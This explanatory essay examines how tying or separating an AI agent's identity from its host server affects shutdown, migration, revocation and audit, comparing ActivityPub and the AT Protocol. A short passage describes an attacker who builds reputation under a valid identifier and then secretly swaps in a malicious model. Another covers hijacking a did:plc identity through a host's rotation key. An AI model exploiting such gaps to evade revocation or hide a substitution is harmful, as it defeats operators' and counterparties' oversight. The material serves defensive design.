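# Portable identity for AI agents: what separating an agent's identity from its host does to shutdown, migration and audit

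## What identity and hosting mean for an AI agent

An AI agent that deals with outsiders needs an identity. Its designers can tie that identity to the server that hosts the agent's account, or let the agent keep it when the account moves to another server. This choice affects how people stop the agent, withdraw its permissions, check what it has done and find out who is responsible for it.

An agent here is an AI system that pursues a task by acting through tools or accounts, with some independence from step-by-step human direction. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and that others expect to answer for it. Before such agents existed, social networks that spread their accounts over many independent servers had to decide whether to tie a human user's identity to the server hosting the account, and two protocols made opposite choices. Under ActivityPub, which Mastodon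 uses, an account has a server-bound identity, whose identifier contains the server's address and cannot leave or outlast that server. Under the AT Protocol, which Bluesky uses, an account has a portable identity, which stays the same when the account changes servers.

The AT Protocol's *FAQ* gives portability as the main reason its developers did not adopt ActivityPub. It argues that portability protects users from sudden bans, server shutdowns and policy disagreements. But people may want to impose a sudden ban on a misbehaving agent, so a protection designed for human users should be reconsidered when the user is a program.

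### The parts of a running agent

For example, firm A might operate a purchasing agent that asks suppliers for quotes, compares the quotes and places orders. The agent has a public account on a server, H1, where it publishes its requests and confirms its orders. Its program runs on a machine that firm A rents from a cloud company, and the program sends questions to an AI model that provider M runs. Later, firm A moves the account from H1 to another server, H2.

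This agent is invented, but its construction is ordinary. It has eight layers, and several different parties hold them.

| Layer | What it is | In the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The string by which others refer to the agent | A name at H1, or one independent of H1 |
| Keys | Secret numbers for signing records and changing the identity | Signing key with H1; firm A may hold a key that controls the identity |
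| Public record | Posts and other data that anyone can read | On H1 |
| Private logs | The history of calls to the model and to tools, with their results | In firm A's own storage |
| Memory | Notes that the agent reads and rewrites between tasks | On the rented machine |
| Program | Code that calls the model and runs the tools | On the rented machine |
| Model | The trained network whose outputs decide the next step | With provider M |
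| Operator | Whoever deploys the agent | Firm A |

Real agents can be separated into much the same parts. Void is a conversational agent on Bluesky, built and run by Cameron Pfiffer of the agent-software company Letta. The settings file in the public code of *void* has separate entries for the account's username and password, the server that hosts the account, the server that keeps the agent's memory, and the model. An operator can change one of these without changing the others. *ATProtocol is good infrastructure for AI collective intelligence* (Pfiffer, 2026) describes Void as running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but able to use other models. Pfiffer expects that if Bluesky disappeared, Void could move to another host with its reputation intact, but does not describe an actual move. Void also posts on X under a second identifier, a separate account that cannot change hosts.

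The layers can also change while the account name stays the same. Swift (2026), in *AI Agents on (in?) the Atmosphere*, surveyed agents with AT Protocol accounts and found four common parts: a text-based social account, a written description of the agent's character and values, a memory that the agent can rewrite, and scheduled jobs in which it reviews recent events. Some of these agents can edit their own character description during these jobs. Swift asks whether the result is still the same agent, which the account name cannot show because it is the same either way.

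The table lists the public record and private logs separately because agents differ so much in what they publish. Void writes its memories, reasoning traces and tool calls to its public record. A purchasing agent could hardly do the same without showing suppliers what their competitors charge. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is now standardising the core of the AT Protocol, but the charter of its *Authenticated Transfer (atp)* group puts the transfer of non-public data out of scope. Firm A's logs therefore stay wherever firm A keeps them, whatever happens to the account.

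### Account host, runtime host, model provider

"Hosting provider" can mean any of three parties here, and arguments about moving agents go wrong when they slide from one to another.

The account host is the server that stores the agent's account and public record. In the AT Protocol, this is a Personal Data Server (PDS). According to *Authenticated Transfer* (Newbold and Holmgren, 2025), the PDS also holds the key that signs new records and can mark the account as taken down. The runtime host is whoever operates the computers that run the agent's program. The model provider is the company or machine that supplies the model's outputs.

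One company may fill two of these roles. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a service in which customers define the task, tools and limits, and Anthropic runs both the agent and the model. Other services split the roles. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out an agent runtime that accepts models from OpenAI and Google as well as those in Amazon's own catalogue. A firm with its own servers and a downloadable model could be account host, runtime host and model provider at once.

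The AT Protocol separates identity only from the account host. In Newbold and Holmgren's architecture, the purchasing agent's program would be a client, software that logs in to the account host and writes records there. The protocol does not cover where that client runs or which model it uses. When firm A moves the account to H2, the rented machine keeps running and provider M keeps serving the model. If M cuts firm A off, a portable account does not restore access to the model.

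Calls for "portable" agent identity often go beyond the AT Protocol's test, which an agent can meet by changing account hosts under one identifier. In slides for an International Telecommunication Union workshop, Fayad (2026) proposed a standard agent identity that carries across trust domains and is not locked to any platform or vendor. An agent could meet the AT Protocol's test and still depend entirely on one vendor's runtime and model.

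### Names and addresses

Computer networking has long faced the question of why an identifier should break when the thing it identifies moves. *On the Naming and Binding of Network Destinations* (Saltzer, 1993; first published in 1982) starts by distinguishing a name, which identifies what you want, from an address, which identifies where it is. To let a service move between computers without losing its identity, the network keeps a table that links the service's name to the computer now running it. When the service moves, someone updates the table entry and leaves the name unchanged.

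Saltzer's example of this mistake comes from the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The name "RADC-Multics" referred to a particular port on the network, though it looked like the name of a computing service at the Rome Air Development Center. Anyone who moved the computer to a different port had to either teach the users a new name or change the tables in every other computer on the network. Saltzer took the need to change more than one table as the sign that the name was really an address.

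Renaming is so hard because names get copied to places no administrator can reach. A table can record that a service has moved from node 5 to node 6, but the service's name also appears in users' programs, documentation and scribbled notes. The purchasing agent's identifier likewise appears in suppliers' address books, contracts and old order confirmations. If the identifier contains H1's address, all of these copies still point to H1 after the account has left.

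Rodriguez (2026), in *Agent Identity URI Scheme*, applies Saltzer's argument to AI agents. In one example, an invoice-approval agent has a web address at its company, Acme. When Acme changes cloud providers, the address changes, and every workflow that refers to the old one fails. Audit logs also become ambiguous, because a reader who finds an old and a new identifier cannot tell whether they belong to one agent or two.

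The example overstates the trouble somewhat. Its address is under acme.com, a domain that Acme controls, so Acme could point the domain at the new provider's machines without changing the address. The reference has to break only when the address belongs to the provider, because then the customer cannot take it along. Rodriguez's own scheme uses this distinction by including in each identifier the domain of the organisation that vouches for the agent. An agent can therefore change machines freely, but by definition it becomes a different agent if it changes organisations.

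The AT Protocol puts Saltzer's table between the name and the host. Each account has a readable handle, such as alice.pds.com in the AT Protocol's documentation. The handle leads to a permanent identifier (did:plc:12345 in the same example), which leads to a document giving the account's signing key and current host. Because this handle contains the host's domain, Alice might well need a new one after a move. Other people's references to her account rely on the permanent identifier, which would stay the same.

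### Identifiers, signatures and credentials

The permanent identifier in that example is a decentralized identifier (DID), a type that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardises. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026) defines a DID as a string in three parts: the letters "did", the name of a method, and an identifier specific to that method. Software can look up a DID to obtain a DID document, which lists public keys and may list service addresses. The method determines how people create, look up, update and deactivate the DID. Most AT Protocol accounts use the method did:plc, which keeps a signed log of changes in a public directory. The protocol also supports did:web, which puts a domain name inside the identifier. A did:web identity can survive a change of account host, but its holder must keep the domain.

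Sporny and colleagues distinguish the subject of a DID, the thing it identifies, from the controller, which can change the DID document. They allow the controller to be a person, an organisation or autonomous software. The purchasing agent could therefore be the subject of a DID that firm A controls, or it could control its own. Portable identity is compatible with both arrangements, and much of the disagreement about whether it weakens oversight arises because people have different arrangements in mind.

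An identity's owner proves control of it with public-key signatures. The owner has two mathematically linked numbers, keeps one secret (the private key) and publishes the other (the public key). Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. The check fails if even one character of the message changes. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true or that the signer was the owner rather than a thief.

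Who holds the signing key also matters. An AT Protocol account host normally holds it, so a valid signature on the purchasing agent's order confirmation shows that H1 signed it for that account. A supplier who treats the confirmation as coming from firm A is trusting H1 not to forge it. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which each agent instead has a digital wallet with its own private key, and only the agent with that key may update its DID document. Because a language model cannot compute signatures itself, the agents call separate tools to do so. The prototype keeps the wallet in ordinary files, so whoever controls the machine could copy the key, and giving the key to the agent comes close to giving it to the runtime host.

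A DID need not reveal anything about its subject, so Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues provide that information through verifiable credentials, which are statements about a DID's holder signed by an issuer. The holder keeps the credential and presents it when asked, and a verifier checks the signature and decides whether to trust the issuer. For example, firm A could issue a credential stating that the agent with a certain DID may order goods for firm A up to a set amount. Since the credential names the DID and not H1, it would still apply after the move to H2. With a server-bound identity, firm A would have to issue a new credential after the move. Connecting the DID to a firm or person who can be held responsible takes further evidence, such as a credential from an issuer the supplier already trusts.

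### What exactly has the identity?

So far "the agent's identity" has meant the identity of an account, but the phrase can cover much more. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) separate four kinds of machine identity because, they argue, confusing them leads to solutions that do not fit the problem.

Model identity covers the trained network's weights (the numbers learned in training), architecture and origin. It stays stable until someone retrains the model, and every customer of provider M who uses the same model shares it. Agent identity covers a particular configuration, including the standing instructions, persona, tools and credentials, all of which can change. Otsuka and colleagues locate most identity-related weaknesses here, since an attacker can insert instructions or steal credentials without altering the model. Workload identity picks out one running process on one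 machine, usually through a short-lived certificate. Thousands of such processes may run the same configuration at once. Delegated identity is what a person or organisation has authorised the software to do, as when firm A grants the purchasing agent an access token for its ordering system. Otsuka and colleagues treat it as different in kind from the other three, because a model, an agent or a workload can carry delegated permissions.

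A portable account identifier does not fit neatly into this scheme. It is closest to agent identity, but Otsuka and colleagues give that a lifetime of a session or a task, while an account may last for years and outlive several models and versions of the instructions. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes how someone could exploit this gap by registering a valid DID, building up a good reputation under it, then secretly swapping in a malicious model. Every signature would still be valid. Workload certificates would not expose the swap either, since they identify the machine or container that is running, not the weights. The paper proposes tying the DID to a fingerprint of the model and to measurements of the agent's behaviour. Neither the AT Protocol nor ActivityPub has such a link, so on both networks the continuity of an account is weak evidence that the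 agent behind it is still the same.

### Shutdown, migration, audit and revocation

People who worry about portable agents often run together four acts that touch different layers.

Shutdown means stopping the agent's program. Firm A and the cloud company can both do this, and Provider M can get close by refusing to supply outputs. H1 cannot, because taking down the account only stops the agent from communicating publicly there. The program keeps running and may still place orders through a supplier's website.

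Migration means moving the account, its record and its active status from one account host to another. Newbold and Holmgren explain that in the AT Protocol, this involves uploading a copy of the record to the new host, then updating the DID document to list the new host and a new signing key. When the purchasing agent migrates, H2 replaces H1 in its DID document, but its DID stays the same.

Audit means working out afterwards what the agent did and on whose authority. Some of the evidence is in the public record, and usually more is in private logs. Anthropic's managed service, for example, logs every model call, tool call and result, so someone with access can reconstruct a whole run. A supplier in a dispute with firm A could read the public record at H2 but would need firm A's cooperation, or a court order, to see private logs like these.

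Revocation means making a key, credential or permission invalid before it expires. If firm A revokes the agent's credential for placing orders, the program keeps running and the account stays open. A supplier will refuse the agent's next order if it checks the credential's current status, but may well accept it if it relies on last month's check.

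## How ActivityPub ties an account to its server

If H1, the server hosting the purchasing agent's account, runs Mastodon, the agent's identifier is a web address at H1, such as h1.example/users/buyer. Firm A can open another account for the agent at H2, but that account will have an H2 address, and other servers will treat it as a new account.

The W3C specification *ActivityPub* (Lemmer-Webber, Tallon and colleagues, 2018) ties an account to its server through a rule about identifiers. Accounts, posts and actions such as "likes" are all objects in the protocol, and the objects that represent accounts are called actors. Every lasting object must have a globally unique identifier, normally a web address whose domain belongs to the server where the object originated. A user with accounts on two servers therefore has two actors, and the protocol has no identifier for the user behind them. *ActivityPub*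 lists bots among the protocol's users, and they take part as people do, through accounts on servers.

An actor's identifier is also a link to a short document, the actor object, which gives the addresses of the account's inbox and outbox. Other servers deliver messages to the inbox, and the outbox lists what the account has published. When the purchasing agent asks a supplier for a quote, its program submits the request to H1 through Mastodon's own programming interface. H1 then fetches the supplier's actor object, finds the inbox address and delivers the message there.

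### How other servers check a sender

The 2018 standard does not specify how a server should verify who sent it a message. Developers settled on a convention, which Barrett and nightpool documented in *ActivityPub and HTTP Signatures* (2024), a report for a W3C community group. They call it a custodial trust model because each server keeps its users' private keys and signs messages for them. The 16 software projects they surveyed accounted for 96% of the network's registered users.

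An order confirmation from the purchasing agent would go through these steps:

1. H1 computes a hash of the message, a short fingerprint that changes if the message changes. It signs the hash, the date and the destination with the agent's private key.
2. H1 sends the message along with the signature and the web address of the matching public key. That address usually points to the agent's actor object at H1.
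3. The supplier's server fetches the actor object, reads the public key and confirms that the key's address matches the one in the request.
4. The supplier's server recomputes the hash, checks that the date is recent (Barrett and nightpool suggest allowing a little over an hour) and verifies the signature.

All of this depends on H1, which holds the private key, publishes the public key and can replace both. Barrett and nightpool therefore conclude that the signatures verify the sending account, or at least its server.

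The signatures also cover only the delivery of a message, so they leave no lasting signed record of it. A supplier who wants to check last year's order confirmation has to fetch it again from H1, which is impossible if H1 has closed. Some servers sign the posts themselves, but Barrett and nightpool found uneven support for this. They also describe servers that change an account's key without announcing it, so that the user can plausibly deny old activity. That deniability may suit a private person, but it is undesirable in a purchasing record.

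### Moving a Mastodon account

Mastodon lets users move to another server, within the limits of this design. According to the documentation of Mastodon, firm A would move the purchasing agent as follows:

1. Firm A opens a new account at H2.
2. In the new account's settings, firm A names the H1 account as an alias, which shows that the new account accepts the move.
3. Firm A logs in at H1, enters the new account's name and the old account's password, and selects "Move followers".
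4. H1 sends a Move message to the servers of the agent's followers.
5. Those servers make the followers unfollow the old account and follow the new one, if their software supports Move messages.
6. H1 stops the old account from posting and adds a notice to its profile that points to the new account.

Firm A cannot reverse the transfer of followers, and must wait 30 days before it can move the agent again. The parts of the account fare differently:

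| Part of the account | After the move |
|---|---|
| Identifier | New address at H2 |
| Followers | Switch automatically where their software allows it |
| Followed accounts, blocks, mutes, bookmarks | Firm A can export lists from H1 and import them at H2 |
| Posts and media | Stay at H1; firm A can download an archive but cannot load it into H2 |
| Messages from other accounts | Stay at H1 and do not appear in the archive |

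Kissane warns users about the last of these in *Notes From a Mastodon Migration*. A purchasing agent's missing messages would include the suppliers' quotes, so firm A would need its own copies.

The process works only if H1 is online and cooperative. A draft from the W3C's Social Web Incubator Community Group considers letting H2 send the Move message instead, but rejects this because any server could then take over the followers of any account on the network. The draft therefore requires receiving servers to check that a Move message comes from whoever is responsible for the old account. If they cannot verify this, they may look for a forwarding entry in the old actor object, which H1 also publishes.

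If H1 disappears overnight, or its administrator locks firm A out, firm A can open a new account but cannot prove to other servers that it continues the old one. Firm A could still email its suppliers, but they would have to update their records by hand. For this reason, well-run servers promise several months' warning before they close, according to Fedi.Tips' *Transferring your Mastodon account to another server*.

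### The closure of botsin.space

The nearest real case of a host shutdown affecting many automated accounts is botsin.space, a Mastodon server for bots that its administrator, Colin, launched in April 2017. On 29 October 2024 Colin announced that it would close, and new sign-ups stopped at once. The plan was to make the server read-only soon after 15 December and keep it online at least into March 2025. It became read-only on 16 December, according to muffinlabs' *botsin.space postmortem* (2024), Colin's account of the closure. Bots could no longer post after that, but their owners could still log in, move their accounts and request archives.

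According to the announcement, botsin.space had a few thousand active accounts, which had produced about 32 million posts. Mastodon.social, the network's best-known server, had over 2 million users and about 110 million posts. Botsin.space therefore had thousands of posts per active account, compared with about 55 per user on mastodon.social. The postmortem gives lower figures for monthly activity. Active accounts rose from 700 to 1,100 around the time Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, while monthly posts rose from just under one million to three million.

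The server closed mainly because of its cost. File storage and bandwidth were the largest expense and kept growing, the database had reached 191 gigabytes, and a recent Mastodon upgrade had slowed the server so much that it needed more hardware. Donations had never covered the bills, and Colin no longer wanted to run it. AI agents that post as often as these bots would be similarly expensive to host, so their operators cannot assume that a volunteer server will last.

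Several people and organisations offered to fund the server or take it over. A takeover could have kept every bot's address working, since the addresses depend only on who runs the domain and holds the data. But it would have given the new owner the bots' private keys and whatever data the server stored about their creators. Colin refused, mainly to protect the creators' privacy, but also because some of the organisations were on good terms with Meta, and botsin.space had blocked Meta's network, Threads. At least one offer came from a known bad actor using a throwaway account.

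The owners could therefore keep their bots' followers only by moving to another server. In *Trunk & Tidbits, October 2024*, Piper and Chaput of the Mastodon team told them to set up accounts elsewhere before botsin.space went offline, so that they could transfer the followers. They could not transfer the bots' old posts.

The bots' programs ran elsewhere and connected to botsin.space over the internet, so they survived the loss of their accounts. In *New fediverse instance for my bots*, Bortzmeyer (2025) describes how it was "surprisingly difficult" to find a new home for two of the bots, which answer technical queries about the internet's naming and routing systems. Many servers had closed sign-ups or took a long time to approve them. Others banned bots or merely tolerated them. Some banned certain words, which would not work for a bot that has to repeat any domain name a user asks about.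 Some servers had apparently never hosted a bot that needed to read its notifications. One accepted the program's connection but never sent the regular signals that show a connection is alive, and another returned errors to every streaming request. Both bots finally went to the server that hosted Bortzmeyer's main account, and by 11 January 2025 they were answering queries again.

Some bots probably disappeared because nobody thought they were worth the trouble of moving. *Thanksgiving challenge, bots edition* is a maintainer's account of having five bots on botsin.space and wanting to move three. This was an easy case, because maintainers had almost seven weeks' notice before posting stopped and the administrator wanted to help.

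### The case for server-bound identity

The same restrictions can help people who have to deal with a misbehaving agent. Anyone who receives a message from h1.example/users/buyer can see which server hosts the account and complain to its administrator, who can delete the account and may be able to reach its owner. At botsin.space, naming a bot's creator in its profile was good manners but not a rule. When people asked for an owner's contact details, Colin almost never gave them out but passed messages on instead, so a complaint could reach the owner even if the person complaining never learned who that was.

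Other servers can also block every account on a server at once. In October 2024, a wave of spam bots spread through servers with open registration. In *The Sunny Gardener* (2024), the administrator of the Mastodon server sunny.garden reports blocking most of the affected servers, and thanks a group called IFTAS for helping to coordinate blocks and for contacting the administrators of the servers where the bots were running. The bots kept running for several days, but most of the affected servers eventually removed them and closed registration. Blocking whole servers let sunny.garden protect its users without identifying each bot. A block also cuts off a server's innocent users, which gives administrators a reason to watch the accounts they host. For example, botsin.space blocked a large server called mamot.fr, so users there could not reach Bortzmeyer's bots.

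Perhaps the best argument for tying an account to its server is that the old host can stop a dishonest agent from taking its accumulated trust elsewhere. If H1 suspends the purchasing agent for placing fraudulent orders, firm A can open an account at H2, but the agent will start there without followers or a history unless H1 agrees to send a Move message. The same control is why a failed server does so much damage to honest users.

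All of this depends on the host being independent of the operator, which ActivityPub does not require. Piper and Chaput pointed botsin.space's users to ActivityBot, a small program by Terence Eden that lets a bot run as its own server. If firm A ran its agent this way, complaints to the administrator would go to firm A. Other servers could still block the agent's domain, but firm A could register a new one, though the agent would lose its followers. Blocks also do little to stop an agent from reading public posts. Barrett and nightpool report that blocked servers have got around restrictions by sending requests signed from domains that nobody had blocked. Server-bound identity therefore gives outsiders the most control when the agent is on a shared server whose administrator has other users to protect.

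### Proposed repairs

Developers have proposed several ways to make moving an account easier. The closest to becoming a standard is LOLA (Live Online Account Portability), the Community Group draft that rules out Move messages from the new server. The Data Transfer Initiative's *ActivityPub and account portability* explains the process. H2 requests access to the account from H1, and firm A logs in at H1 to approve the request. H2 then copies the posts, likes, block list and list of followed accounts. Once firm A has checked the copy, it can tell H1 to notify followers and redirect old links.

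LOLA would preserve an account's posts but not its identifier. Each copied post gets a new address at H2, along with a "breadcrumb" that records its old address and author. H2 could invent a breadcrumb, so the draft recommends that other servers check whether the old actor object at H1 points to the new account. Under the draft, H1 should keep that pointer online for at least a year. The draft does not cover servers that are already offline, and transferring the identity itself is out of scope.

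LOLA's main purpose is to let users leave when they disagree with a moderation decision or when other servers block theirs. The draft therefore recommends that H1 let even suspended accounts copy their data out, and that servers make an exception to their blocks for account moves. This would help someone whom an administrator has banned unfairly, but it would also let a fraudulent agent take its posts to a more tolerant host. H2's administrator could still review or refuse the posts, and H1 would still control the Move message.

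LOLA was still far from being a standard in mid-2026. The W3C started a new Social Web Working Group that January, and the Social Web Foundation's *New Social Web Working Group at W3C* (2026) announced that LOLA would move into it. Connected Places' *Fediverse Report* calls LOLA only a potential deliverable of the group, which runs until January 2028. In May, the group's chair, Kazemi (2026), confirmed that it had adopted drafts of ActivityPub and of the specifications for its data format and vocabulary, but LOLA was not among them. LOLA 0.3, dated 1 June, was an unofficial draft, and activitypub.rocks' *LOLA Portability for ActivityPub 0.3 available* (2026) calls it a minor bugfix release.

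Every feature in the group's official specifications needs at least two independent implementations. Data Transfer Initiative's *ActivityPub Account Portability Testbed* can act as the old server, but not yet as the new one. According to Connected Places, the design is largely finished, and the main obstacle is getting organisations such as Mastodon interested in implementing it.

*FEP-ef61* (silverpill, 2023) goes further and changes the identifier itself, putting a DID where the server's domain would normally go. Software must support did:key, a method in which the DID is an encoded public key. Every account and post carries a signature from the matching private key, so readers can check it without trusting the server that delivered it. The actor object lists the servers that hold copies of the account, and these servers forward new messages to one another. If both H1 and H2 held the purchasing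 agent's account and H1 closed, the agent could continue at H2 under the same identifier. Firm A could keep the private key itself or leave it with a server it trusts.

This would remove much of the control that server-bound identity gives outsiders, since blocking H1 would no longer isolate an agent that is also hosted at H2. Because a did:key identifier is made from the key, firm A also could not replace a stolen key without giving the agent a new identity. silverpill is considering other DID methods, including did:web. The proposal is still a draft, and it lists five implementations, including the server programs Streams and Forte but not Mastodon.

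*PortaFed* builds on FEP-ef61 to let users move their accounts when the old server has vanished or turned hostile. The user exports the account, and software combines hashes of the exported items into a fingerprint. The user signs the fingerprint together with the destination's identity, and the new server checks the signature with the user's public key, without contacting the old server. The developers have written a draft and a reference implementation, and have asked other ActivityPub developers to review them.

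If H1 vanished, firm A could use PortaFed only if it had an export made before the failure and the agent's private key, which H1 normally keeps under today's custodial model. The signature on the export would prove only that the key's holder approved this set of posts, not that the set was complete. Firm A could leave out the confirmations of disputed orders before signing, and H2 could not detect the gap from the export alone.

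## How the AT Protocol separates an account from its host

Under the AT Protocol, the purchasing agent can move from H1 to H2 and keep its identifier, followers and old posts. The live network has allowed such moves since February 2024, according to *Migrating PDS Account with `goat`*, a guide by the Bluesky engineer Newbold. They work because a public directory, rather than the host, records who controls each identity, and because anyone can check an account's posts without relying on the server that stores them. But in practice, almost every account still needs its host's cooperation to leave.

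### The identifier and its log

Unlike the did:key identifiers in silverpill's proposal, a did:plc identifier does not depend on one permanent key. It comes from the first entry in a log, and later entries can replace every key while the identifier stays the same. PLC Directory's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025) calls these entries operations. An ordinary operation contains the complete state of the identity, in these fields:

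| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| type | Marks this as a creation or update |
| rotationKeys | One to five public keys that can change the identity |
| verificationMethods | The signing key for the account's records |
| alsoKnownAs | The account's handle |
| services | The address of the current account host |
| prev | The hash of an earlier operation; empty in the first one |
| sig | A signature from one of the rotation keys |

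There is also a short operation that deactivates an identity permanently.

When firm A opens the agent's account at H1, H1's software creates the identifier as follows:

1. It fills in every field except the signature.
2. It converts the operation to a fixed binary format, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and signs them with a rotation key.
3. It adds the signature and computes the SHA-256 hash of the whole signed operation. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into 256 bits.
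4. It writes the hash in base32, an alphabet of 32 letters and digits, and keeps the first 24 characters.
5. It puts "did:plc:" in front and submits the operation to the directory.

The identifier is "did:plc:" followed by the first 24 characters of base32(SHA-256(signed first operation)). Each base32 character represents 5 bits, so the identifier keeps 120 bits of the hash. Finding a different first operation that matched the agent's identifier would take around 2^120 attempts, far more than any computer could make. Anyone can repeat the calculation to check that an identifier matches a first operation. The first operation includes H1's address, but moving to H2 only adds a new operation to the log, so the first operation and the identifier stay the same.

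Suppose firm A registers a rotation key of its own and later moves the agent. The log would then contain three operations:

| Operation | What it changes | Signed with | Value of prev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Creates the identity at H1 | H1's rotation key | Empty |
| 2 | Adds firm A's rotation key above H1's | H1's rotation key | Hash of operation 1 |
| 3 | Names H2 as host, with a new signing key | H1's or firm A's rotation key | Hash of operation 2 |

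The directory checks each signature against the rotation keys in the operation that prev points to. If the signature is valid, the directory adds a timestamp and stores the operation permanently. The log is public, so a supplier could look up every host and handle the agent has ever had.

The directory does not check whether a handle or host address is true, so a fraudster could create an identity that claims a handle under firm A's domain. Newbold and Holmgren therefore require software to check that the identity names the domain and that the domain points back to the identity, through its DNS records or a file on its website. If firm A uses its own domain for the agent's handle, the agent can keep that handle when it changes hosts. The handle also shows suppliers that whoever controls the domain approved its link to the identity.

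### Rotation keys and the 72-hour window

A rotation key lets its holder change anything about the identity except the identifier. The signing key can only sign the account's records, unless someone also lists it as a rotation key, which the specification advises against.

Each operation lists the account's rotation keys in descending order of authority. Any key can sign a change alone, even one that removes a higher key. The holder of a higher key can cancel an operation signed by a lower key by submitting a replacement within 72 hours. The replacement's prev field points to the last good operation, so the log forks there and the directory follows the new branch.

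For example, the agent's account is at H1, with firm A's key first in the list of rotation keys and H1's key second. On Monday at 09:00, an attacker who has broken into firm A's email gets H1 to sign an operation that moves the agent to the attacker's server and replaces all the rotation keys with the attacker's.

| Time since the attack | If firm A notices after 50 hours | If firm A notices after 80 hours |
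|---|---|---|
| 0 hours (Monday 09:00) | The directory accepts the attacker's operation | The same |
| 50 hours (Wednesday 11:00) | Firm A submits a replacement signed with its own key; the directory accepts it, and the identity points to H1 again | The attacker still controls the agent's identity |
| 72 hours (Thursday 09:00) | The window closes, with firm A in control | The window closes, with the attacker in control |
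| 80 hours (Thursday 17:00) | Nothing further happens | Firm A submits the same replacement, and the directory rejects it |

In the 80-hour case, firm A has permanently lost the identity because the attacker's operation removed its key. If the attacker had left firm A's key in the list, firm A could still sign an ordinary update naming H1 as the host again, but the attacker's operation would remain part of the valid history.

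Even in the 50-hour case, the attacker could have published orders for two days under an identity that passed every check, and cancelling the operation would not have stopped any resulting shipments from suppliers. If the attacker had stolen firm A's own key, firm A could not have undone the change even after 50 minutes, because no key ranks above it.

The attack is adapted from *Proposal: seal and unseal operations for did:plc* (ngerakines.me, 2026), which also points out that the attacker can repeat it. After firm A restores the identity, the attacker can keep getting new signatures from H1 until firm A regains control of its email and password. Firm A could remove H1's key from the list, but then H1 could no longer change the handle, replace the signing key or help with a move. The proposal would add a "seal" that lets a higher key suspend the keys below it for a limited time, so that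 a single operation could cancel the attacker's change and block the next one. The seal would expire in case its owner lost the higher key, but the expiry date would be public, so the attacker would know when to try again.

The 72-hour window helps only if someone notices the change in time. Firm A's software could watch the directory's live stream of new operations for the agent's identifier. PLC Keeper, an app that was still in testing in late 2026, offers similar monitoring for individuals. Its *Join the testing cohort* describes how the app stores a user's recovery keys, sends alerts about changes and can reverse them within the window.

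### Signed repositories

The AT Protocol keeps all of an account's public records in one repository, which the account can take to a new host. Moving an agent's identity would be of limited use if its record stayed on the old host, as posts do on Mastodon. According to Newbold and Holmgren, repositories range from kilobytes to hundreds of megabytes and can hold up to millions of records.

The repository is a type of Merkle tree, in which each node contains the hashes of the items below it. Changing one order confirmation changes its hash and the hash of every node above it, up to the top of the tree. The host signs a short object called a commit, which contains the top hash, so one signature covers every record in the repository.

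Suppose a supplier has a copy of an order confirmation, together with the commit and the nodes that connect the two. To check the copy, the supplier's software:

1. looks up the agent's DID and finds its signing key;
2. hashes the confirmation and checks that the node above contains this hash;
3. repeats this for each node up to the top;
4. checks that the commit contains the top hash and has a valid signature.

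The supplier never needs to contact H1. The copy can come from a relay (a service that collects updates from many hosts and rebroadcasts them) or from the supplier's own files.

Even if H1 has not forged the confirmation, a valid signature does not show that the account's holder is authorized to make commitments for firm A. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study that uses the AT Protocol for dealings between agents and businesses, leaves that question to the application. An account can also delete records from its repository.

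Links between records also survive a move. A record's address consists of the account's DID, the record type and a key for that record, and does not include the host. If a supplier's quote links to the agent's request, the link still identifies the same request after the agent moves to H2. The link can also include a hash of the request, which would show whether firm A had since edited it.

Images and other media files are stored outside the repository, but records refer to them by their hashes. A new host can therefore accept a media file from any source and check it against the hash.

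### Moving with the old host's help

AT Protocol's *Account Migration* describes the normal procedure. For the purchasing agent, it would go like this:

1. Firm A gets a short-lived token from H1, signed with the agent's current signing key.
2. Firm A gives H2 the token and the agent's DID, plus an invitation code if H2 requires one. H2 creates an account under the same DID but leaves it inactive.
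3. Firm A downloads the repository from H1 as a single file and loads it into H2. It then copies the media files and private preferences.
4. H2 supplies its address, a new signing key and its own rotation key for the agent's identity. Firm A can add a rotation key that it holds itself.
5. Firm A asks H1 to sign an operation with these details. H1 emails a code to the account's registered address, and after firm A enters the code, H1 signs the operation and returns it.
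6. Firm A passes the operation to H2, which checks that it will work and submits it to the directory. The agent's DID now leads to H2.
7. Firm A activates the account at H2 and deactivates the one at H1.

Firm A can abandon the move any time before step 6 without affecting the agent's identity or its account at H1. After that step, services that look up the agent will find H2 at once, but some that have saved the old details may reject its requests for up to 24 hours. Followers do not have to do anything, because they follow the DID. Firm A must give the agent's program the login details for H2.

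A large account can take days to move. The standard server software accepts up to 1,000 media uploads a day from one IP address, so an agent with 5,000 product photos would need five days unless H2 raised the limit. Data in outside services, such as a separate system for direct messages, does not move with the account.

Hosts can also refuse accounts moving from other hosts. According to Newbold's 2024 guide, Bluesky's own hosts did not accept accounts from elsewhere because large imports slowed the servers for other users. *Account Migration* still gives Bluesky as an example of a host that lets accounts move in only if they started there.

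### Moving when the old host is offline or refuses

To move the account without H1's help, firm A needs its own rotation key. The AT Protocol guide to recovery keys explains how to register one with higher priority than the host's key. H1 must sign this change after firm A confirms it with an emailed code, so firm A has to register the key before H1 fails or the two are in dispute.

| What firm A needs | If H1 helps | If H1 is offline or refuses |
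|---|---|---|
| Rotation key | H1's key is enough | Firm A's own key, registered in advance above H1's |
| Signing key for the token | H1 uses the existing key | Firm A makes a temporary key |
| Repository | H1's current copy | A backup, or a copy from a relay |
| Media and preferences | Copies from H1 | Backups |

In this case the identity moves before the data:

1. Firm A gets an invitation to H2, if H2 requires one.
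2. Firm A signs an operation with its own rotation key, naming H2 as the host and adding the temporary signing key.
3. Firm A signs a token with the temporary key, and H2 creates an account under the agent's DID.
4. Firm A loads its backups into H2.
5. Firm A signs another operation, which replaces the temporary key with H2's signing key and removes H1's rotation key.
6. Firm A activates the account at H2.

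Because firm A's key ranks above H1's, H1 cannot reverse an operation that firm A has signed. If H1's key ranked higher, H1 could cancel the move within 72 hours.

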